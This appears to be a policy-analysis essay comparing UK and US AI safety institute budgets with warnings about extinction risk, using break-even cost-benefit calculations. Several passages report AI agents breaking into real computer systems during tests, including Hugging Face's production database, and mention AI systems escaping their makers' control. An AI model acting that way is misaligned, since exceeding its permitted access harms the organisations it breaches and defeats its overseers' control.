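Political scientists have tested whether party platforms predict federal spending. In *Mandates and Policy Outputs* (1990), Ian Budge and Richard Hofferbert compared how much of each American party platform since 1948 dealt with each subject with that subject's later share of federal spending, and found a strong relationship. Gary King and Michael Laver (1993) reanalysed the data and concluded that platforms had little or no effect of their own. Budge, Hofferbert and Michael McDonald replied that voters get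 what they were promised if spending matches the platform, whatever caused the match.

*The President's Legislative Influence from Public Appeals* (Brandice Canes-Wrone, 2001) compared presidents' budget requests with what Congress provided, and found that presidents did better when they promoted a popular request to the nation. This is some evidence that speeches can affect budgets, but those presidents were asking for specific amounts, while someone who warns about extinction may not be asking for money.

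### The order of events

The table sets the main warnings and incidents beside the decisions of the two governments.

| Date | Warnings and incidents | British decisions | American decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | Open letter calls for a pause in AI development | £100 million for a taskforce | – |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | – | – |
| October–November 2023 | Sunak and Harris speak of threats to humanity | Institute founded | Institute announced |
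| February–June 2025 | – | Institute renamed, then given £240 million | Institute renamed |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos finds thousands of software flaws | Cyber Shield proposed | Director removed, testing agreements signed, publication stopped |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | – | Obernolte repeats his call for $100 million |
| September 2026 | New survey of AI researchers; hack of an Australian government website revealed | – | Voluntary White House accord |
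| October 2026 | Flaws in PHP force websites offline | £120 million for AISI and a unit for rogue agents | Plan to move the centre's senior officials to the White House |

### Britain's first £100 million and the change of name

The British government announced the taskforce's £100 million in April 2023, about five weeks before the Center for AI Safety released its statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the funding. Earlier warnings included a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and raised the danger of losing control of civilisation. But ministers presented the taskforce largely as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months before the announcement, and a wish not to fall behind explains the funding at least as well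 as fear of extinction does.

The warnings had a clearer effect on how the government used the money. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to build "God-like AI". By November the taskforce had become an institute for testing dangerous capabilities, and the government had promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. This suggests that the government was serious about the risks, since it could have held the Bletchley summit for appearances and done nothing more.

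The institute changed its name in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change, although it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Official descriptions from before and after the change do differ. In March 2024, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* described the institute's goal as testing the most advanced AI so that Britain and the world would be prepared for its impact. A year later, Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a fund meant to counter misuse, raise public confidence and increase AI adoption across the economy.

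Four months after the institute was renamed, the Spending Review gave it the £240 million reported by Civil Service World, which roughly continued its existing budget. AISI also launched the Alignment Project that July, so its work on loss of control continued even though the new name and ministers' language seemed to move attention away from it.

### What prompted the October 2026 increase

The extra £120 million followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents.

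The increase also came a month after AI Impacts published the survey in which researchers' median estimate of extinction risk doubled. The timing therefore doesn't show whether ministers were responding to the break-ins or the survey, but the reasons they gave point to more practical dangers. HM Treasury argued that the country would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". It also said the package would give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. The Treasury did not mention extinction. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported warnings that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, but as background to critics' calls for a slowdown.

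The Budget's clearest response to the break-ins was a unit for rogue AI agents, listed in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit is hard to explain without the events of that summer. Narayan had prepared for it on 12 October by announcing that AISI and other public bodies would develop ways to contain such incidents.

Other parts of the package began before the summer's incidents, when ministers were already reacting to faster AI progress. In the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face, Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was promoting the Cyber Shield after Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws in common software. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech on 28 April, the technology secretary,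 Liz Kendall, said that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

Lobbying may also have helped. techUK, a trade association, asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the Budget and called the increase "a welcome win". This does not prove that techUK influenced the decision, because trade associations make many requests and ministers may have already decided.

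The PHP emergency had less time to affect the sums. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. The Treasury announced the £120 million two days later. Officials had probably settled most of the figures before the shutdown, though it may have made the announcement more newsworthy.

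Concern about extinction could have influenced the decision without appearing in the announcement. AISI's staff may have pressed for more research on loss of control while ministers gave reasons that voters would accept more easily. An AI agent that breaks out of a test is also a small example of the failure that worries people who expect extinction. The public evidence fits a response to incidents and growing capabilities better than a response to survey estimates, but only the Treasury's internal papers could show how officials reached £120 million.

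### Why American funding stayed flat

In the United States, the people who gave the early warnings did not control the budget. After Harris spoke of a threat to humanity's existence, the Biden administration asked Congress to give the centre more than the $10 million it was getting. Congress, which had not adopted Harris's warning, did not provide the increase. The administration had tried to act on its words, so it is hard to call them empty rhetoric.

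When Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the centre in 2025, he complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

The proposals for more money came before that summer's best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The administration had requested $27 million or $28 million before the House committee reported its spending bill on 15 May. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan released the draft of a wider AI bill on 4 June. That draft would have authorised $100 million for the centre. The attack gave Obernolte a new argument for money he had already proposed, and in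 the week of the disclosure he told Kratsios that it "underscores the urgency" of the centre's mission, according to FedScoop.

Congressional procedure helps explain why the later bill authorised only $20 million. When Obernolte withdrew his amendment, he cited uncertainty about the centre's needs. But two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that a House rule blocked such amendments before members could formally introduce them, because the Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling. On either account, some lawmakers wanted to act on the danger but failed to secure the funding.

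Eleven AI bills cleared the House science committee that summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told an industry conference that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. In comments to Transformer, Charlie Bullock described a similar pattern as "punctuated equilibria", long periods of little change broken by short bursts of legislation. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed that idea for American politics in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). It would explain why years of warnings led to so little funding, and why a frightening event could still bring a sudden increase.

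### The centre's loss of independence

While its funding stayed flat, the US centre lost much of its independence. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it with him, according to a Reuters summary, carried by CNA, of reporting by The Information. That month the White House removed Collin Burns, who had given up shares in Anthropic to become director. Officials were worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration.

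In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In June, Cairncross and others told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order that gave security a larger role in testing. A national security memo from the same period discussed threats from AI but left the centre out. Some officials complained that the order created a new group to do work the centre already did.

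In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

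Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because the centre might gain influence inside government while outsiders lose the means to check its work.

This history only partly fits Edelman's theory. An administration that wanted testing mainly as a symbol would have reason to advertise it, but this one told the centre to keep its results private. The dispute looks more like a struggle over who controls information about dangerous models. OpenAI wanted the White House to preserve the centre's role, perhaps because it values expert testing, or because it prefers a civilian body that cannot block a release. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow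 the companies down.

### Action that costs little

Some of the strongest measures hardly appear in either budget. By May 2026 all five leading American developers had agreed to give the US centre, CAISI, early access to their models. The agreements are voluntary, but CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do.

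The Trump administration has also used compulsory powers. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Britain, whose leaders spoke more openly about extinction, has not taken such forceful action against a developer. One explanation, from Brunsson's theory, is that a government can reassure companies by promising light regulation and then intervene when a particular model alarms it.

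The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to what Edelman described. Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. But the accord was also a response to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control and to the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned about the technology. These warnings appear to have led to a public promise sooner than to funding.

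California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by passing safety laws for the most advanced AI, so counting only federal measures understates what American governments have done. The proposed FRONTIER Act would replace those laws with national rules requiring developers to publish plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

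In Britain, the charge of empty rhetoric is strongest on legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by October 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. Labour governs alone, so the difficulties of coalition government do not explain the delay. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties governing alone were the most likely to keep their promises.

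Competing aims are a more likely explanation. *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026) praised Britain for not burdening business with "unnecessary red tape" and presented AISI as a national advantage. Funding an expert institute lets ministers show concern about AI without imposing duties on companies they want to attract. AISI does useful work, but it may also make the lack of a law easier to defend.

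Ministers changed their tone after the summer's break-ins. In the speech of 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the government would amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to deal with "loss-of-control" risks. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the duty to report incidents might fall on the operators of essential services that AI agents attack, rather than on the companies that built the agents.

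Britain also depends on American cooperation, whatever it spends. In September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testers had finished with them. AISI regained access after talks with the White House and by mid-October was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Without that access, much of the extra £120 million would have paid for testers who could not test the newest models before release.

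### What two countries cannot settle

Britain and the United States differ in too many ways to show which cause mattered most. Both changed government between the 2023 warnings and the 2026 incidents, and AI improved greatly over the same period. Edelman's and Brunsson's theories are also hard to disprove with two cases, because a critic can call a small budget symbolic and a missing budget hypocrisy. Comparing the 28 countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration would be a better test. Researchers could check whether the countries that spoke most strongly about the danger later spent more, and whether those that had said little raised their spending after incidents.

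The next American appropriation will provide more evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. If Congress gives the centre $28 million or less, that will be no more than the administration requested before the attack on Hugging Face. A much larger sum would suggest that incidents or voters had influenced the budget, though it would be hard to tell which.

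## How to measure the gap fairly

Governments can judge an AI safety budget without first agreeing how likely extinction is. They can calculate the break-even risk reduction:

r = B / (N × V)

Here B is the budget, N is the number of people whose lives count, and V is the value of a statistical life. r is how far the budget must lower the probability of extinction to be worth its cost, which the simple ratio does not show.

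The US centre's budget of about $10 million would break even if it reduced extinction risk by about 3 in a billion, assuming about 340 million Americans and an official value of about $10 million per life. AISI's 2025/26 budget of about £66 million would break even at a reduction of about 5 in ten million, assuming about 69 million people and about £2 million per life. The British figure is about 160 times as high because AISI's budget is larger, and the UK has fewer people and a lower official value per life.

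AISI's £66 million comes to 96p for each person in the UK, so it is worth paying if it lowers each person's chance of dying in an extinction by about one in 2.1 million. The US centre costs 3 cents per American and would need to lower that chance by one in 340 million to be worth paying for.

### Whose lives count, and at what value

To judge whether the spending is worthwhile, a government can count only its own people, which measures the value to its taxpayers, or all 8.3 billion people alive, which measures the value to the world. Counting everyone lowers the break-even reduction 120-fold for Britain and 24-fold for the United States, assuming that every life has the same value as a British or American one. Many poorer countries would use lower values, so the true difference is probably smaller.

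The current values are $14.2 million a life for the United States and about £2.6 million for Britain. Both are meant for small changes in individual risk. For a 5% chance of death, the British value implies that each person would pay £130,000 to avoid the risk. Many people could not afford that, which is a serious problem for the simple ratio.

The break-even calculation is less open to this objection because it changes each person's risk by only one in a few million or less. But extinction also differs from a road accident because everyone dies together. People may care about the survival of their children and their society as well as their own, so the official values may understate the loss.

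With the current values, the US centre's $10 million breaks even at about one in 480 million, and AISI's average of £90 million a year, including the new money, breaks even at about one in 2 million. The calculations that follow use these budgets and values unless stated otherwise.

The same formula works for a budget increase. The additional £120 million that HM Treasury announced for AISI is worth spending if the whole sum lowers the probability of extinction by one in 1.5 million, regardless of how many years the money covers. The extra $17 million that Gates and Szakal listed for the US centre is worth spending if it lowers the probability by about one in 280 million.

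### Whose probability, and over how long

The probability of extinction becomes relevant when someone asks whether a reduction of this size is plausible. Because officials have given almost no figures of their own, the calculation has to name the forecasters it relies on and the period they considered. If the danger is the same every year, a probability *p* over *t* years converts to an annual probability of

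1 − (1 − p)^(1/t).

The table applies this to four forecasts, then shows how much of each year's risk the two institutes would have to remove to break even.

| Forecast | Annual probability | Share AISI must remove | Share the US centre must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster in 2022, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 1/97 | 1/24,000 |
| Median AI expert in 2022, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 1/780 | 1/190,000 |
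| Median AI researcher in 2023, 5% in 100 years (including disempowerment) | 0.05% | 1/1,000 | 1/250,000 |
| Evan Hubinger, more than 10% in a decade | More than 1% | Less than 1/21,000 | Less than 1/5,000,000 |

If the superforecasters' estimate is right, AISI has to remove about 1% of the risk each year to justify its cost, counting only the British lives saved. That would be hard for an institute that cannot block a model's release. Almost any useful result would justify the cost if Hubinger's estimate is right.

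The danger may not be the same every year. If a 1% risk falls entirely within the next ten years, the annual risk during that decade is ten times what it would be if spread over a century. A safety technique discovered this year could also lower the risk for decades, and a fair calculation would count those later benefits. Shulman and Thornley's 7% discount rate would halve the value of a benefit that arrives ten years after the spending, which doubles the risk reduction needed to break even.

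### Three ways to count the spending

The narrowest count includes only the institute's budget, or ideally its actual spending. If the US centre committed about $7.5 million in fiscal 2025, as NIST's overall rate of spending suggests, it needed to reduce the probability of extinction by one in 640 million to break even.

A wider count adds public money for alignment research elsewhere. ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI and at most £21.4 million of public money in the Alignment Project come to about £80 million, or £20 million a year over four years. That figure is probably too high, because Safeguarded AI now pays mainly for secure software, and some of the Alignment Project's money may be part of the more than £15 million in grants AISI lists among its own activities.

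For the United States, NSF's $10.9 million for safe learning, spread over four years, comes to nearly $3 million a year. Five AI Forge awards a year at the first-round limit would add $7.5 million annually. Adding both to the centre's budget would roughly double it.

The widest count includes related security money. Besides AISI's £120 million, the October 2026 Budget contained £335 million over four years, or about £84 million a year, for biosecurity, cyber defence and the unit for rogue AI agents. The equivalent US count includes the $45 million NIST had for other AI work in fiscal 2026.

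| Spending included | UK, per year | UK break-even reduction | US, per year | US break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | £90 million | 1 in 2 million | $10 million | 1 in 480 million |
| Institute and alignment research | £110 million | 1 in 1.6 million | $20 million | 1 in 240 million |
| All of the above and related security | £194 million | 1 in 925,000 | $65 million | 1 in 74 million |

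Even the widest totals are incomplete. HM Treasury also gave £60 million to a scheme that buys research on health care, AI security and safe adoption, but did not divide the sum among the three. techUK gave the scheme's value as £80 million. In the United States, other departments have relevant programmes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help the centre develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

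Much of this wider spending would be useful even if AI could never cause extinction. A programme that protects hospitals from cyberattacks should get credit for that benefit before anyone asks how much it reduces extinction risk. If O is the value of those other benefits, the formula becomes

r = (B − O) / (N × V).

Suppose AISI's work prevents £30 million of cybercrime a year. A lower risk of extinction then has to justify only £60 million of its £90 million budget, and the break-even reduction in that risk falls from one in 2 million to one in 3 million. If the other benefits reach £90 million, AISI is worth funding whatever anyone believes about extinction.

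### Whether spending reaches the break-even point

The next table compares the three published guesses about effectiveness with the break-even reductions by showing the benefit from each pound or dollar of an extra $100 million (about £75 million). A benefit above £1 or $1 means the spending is worthwhile. The exchange rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the £120 million for AISI to $161 million.

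| Assumed reduction from $100 million | US lives only | UK lives only | Everyone, at the British value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 87 million (Jones, baseline model) | $0.55 | £0.03 | £3.30 |
| 1 in 4 million (Shulman and Thornley, cautious case) | $12 | £0.60 | £72 |
| 1 in 14,500 (Jones, simpler calculation) | $3,300 | £165 | £20,000 |

Extra spending passes a cost-benefit test on all three guesses if we count benefits to the whole world, and on two if we count only benefits to the United States. The case is harder for Britain, because its own people would get only 60p of benefit per pound on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption. They consider a reduction in risk five times as large more realistic, which would raise the British benefit to about £3 per pound, though most of their package is not for AI.

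Anyone arguing for a larger AISI budget because of extinction risk therefore needs either evidence that the money is fairly effective or a reason for British taxpayers to protect people abroad. Other countries could give them that reason by agreeing to share the cost.

### The assumptions that matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Result it changes | Size of change |
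|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an extra $100 million | 1 in 87 million to 1 in 14,500 | Benefit per pound or dollar | 6,000 times |
| Lives counted by Britain | 69 million or 8.3 billion | Break-even reduction | 120 times |
| Probability of extinction over a century | 0.1% to 5% | Share of annual risk to remove | 50 times |
| Lives counted by the United States | 340 million or 8.3 billion | Break-even reduction | 24 times |
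| Period of danger | 10 or 100 years | Share of annual risk to remove | 10 times |
| American spending included | $10 million to $65 million | Break-even reduction | 6.5 times |
| British value of a life | £0.8 million to £2.8 million | Break-even reduction | 3.5 times |
| British spending included | £90 million to £194 million | Break-even reduction | 2.2 times |
| American value of a life | $7 million to $14.2 million | Break-even reduction | 2 times |
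| American plan or estimated outturn | $10 million or $7.5 million | Break-even reduction | 1.3 times |

The assumption about the money's effect matters most. Better data would not settle whose lives to count, because that choice is political and moral. Official guidance and accounts could settle the assumptions near the bottom, but those assumptions make little difference.

### If the money does nothing or adds to the danger

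A programme can be worth funding on extinction grounds even if it will probably have no effect. Suppose a year of AISI's work has a 10% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and a 90% chance of doing nothing. The average reduction is one in a million, twice what AISI needs to break even.

Safety spending could also make AI more dangerous. IFP points out that testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the most it can do. Developers might use the same methods to make their products more capable. A successful government test might reassure a company enough to release a model earlier. Faster development is partly the intention in the American case, because the plans Gates and Szakal describe for the centre's extra money include accelerating AI innovation.

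If AISI's work also had a 5% chance of raising the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, the average reduction in the example would fall to one in 2 million, and AISI would only just break even. With a 10% chance of harm, the average would be zero. A fair calculation must include increases in risk, because if the expected loss is large enough to make a tiny reduction valuable, a tiny increase is very harmful. AISI's budget is small compared with what companies spend on improving their models, so any effect it has on speeding up AI development is probably slight, but its reduction in risk may be slight too.

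### A budget based on tasks

Another approach is to list an institute's required tasks and estimate their cost. IFP did this for the US centre, using the tasks in President Trump's AI Action Plan and in Lutnick's announcement renaming the centre. It estimated that basic tests and standards would cost $26 million a year and carrying out every task would cost $84 million.

The larger estimate includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to run tests and follow AI progress, $10.2 million to share findings and work on international standards, and $3.5 million to bring experts into government. Most of the remaining $32 million would pay for leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing power. IFP assumed each technical employee would cost about $350,000 in total.

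By this measure, the centre needs two to six times the $15 million it had in fiscal 2026, including its temporary loan. That gap is much smaller than the simple ratio, which is in the millions, and Congress could check each item. Spending the full $84 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in 57 million.

The estimate depends on accepting its list of tasks, which includes promoting American standards abroad and studying foreign competitors. Neither has much to do with extinction. A different list could also justify more spending. IFP thinks many more people could work on tests for hidden backdoors and resistance to attack before returns began to diminish, but its estimate leaves much of that work to researchers outside government.

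### Changes over time and other countries

A government that considered expected loss would reconsider its budget when the estimated danger changed or safety work became more effective. AI researchers' mean estimate of the risk rose by 13% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. AISI's average budget has since risen by 36%, though the increase also followed the AI incidents of 2026. The US centre's allocation has stayed flat.

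AI safety's share of a wider programme's spending helps to show whether a government is giving it higher priority, but not whether the government spends enough on it. Civil Service World reported that AISI's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, or 12%. The additional £120 million is about 17% of the October 2026 Budget's package of more than £700 million. In the United States, the centre's share of NIST's laboratory funding would rise from 1.3% to 3.8% under the 2027 request, partly because other programmes would shrink.

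The American request was prepared before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, according to IFP. The fiscal 2028 request will therefore be a better test of whether these models changed the administration's view.

Comparing countries requires an adjustment for size. IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its AI centre received the same share of government spending as AISI. That seems too high, because the American federal budget, at roughly $7 trillion, is only about four times British public spending of about £1.3 trillion. Matching AISI's planned £60 million proportionally would take about $320 million, still 32 times the centre's allocation.

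Singapore's institute receives S$10 million a year, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. That is roughly US$1.30 for each of Singapore's 6 million or so people, compared with about $1.75 a person for AISI's £90 million and 3 cents a person in the United States. The Singapore figure needs to be checked against an official budget, especially since the same article probably has the wrong unit for South Korea's institute. It lists that budget as 10 to 20 million won a year, which is less than $20,000 for at least 30 staff.

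Even accurate figures for other countries would show only what governments normally spend, and they could all be spending too little.

### Underspending, inconsistency and insincerity

Critics use the gap to argue that a government spends too little, that its budget contradicts what its officials said, or that those officials did not mean what they said. Each accusation needs different evidence.

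To show that a government is underspending, critics need to identify something it could buy whose benefit would exceed its cost. Useful evidence would include projects that reviewers rated highly but could not fund, dangerous flaws that testers missed because they had too few staff, and trials showing that a safety technique works on powerful models. Ministers' statements about extinction are irrelevant, because a government can underspend on a danger it has never mentioned.

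A government's budget decision is inconsistent if it contradicts the government's own beliefs. Showing this would require a probability of extinction that the government accepted, its view of what more money would achieve, and a budget decision it made at about the same time. Suppose AISI told ministers that a £10 million project would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. At £2.6 million a life, that reduction is worth about £179 million to Britain. If ministers accepted the advice but refused to fund the project without having a better use for the money, their decision would be inconsistent.

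A budget consistent with officials' beliefs about the risk can still be much too low if they underestimate the danger. According to La Nación, Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on AI risks, which could provide a US government estimate. If the report gives a probability and the president adopts it, critics will be able to compare his budget with his beliefs more reliably.

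Insincerity is the hardest of the three to prove because it depends on what officials believed when they spoke. The best evidence would be minutes, draft speeches and private messages showing that they thought the warning was false or never intended to act on it. Budget requests are also evidence, because an official who asked for money and was refused was probably serious. The Biden administration's failed request for the US centre is an example.

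A small budget alone is weak evidence that a government is insincere about extinction risk. Sincere officials may prefer regulation, doubt that more money would help, or fail to persuade the finance ministry. Suppose someone thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 60% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would keep the budget small. Seeing a small budget should raise that person's estimate of the chance of insincerity only from 50% to 57%.
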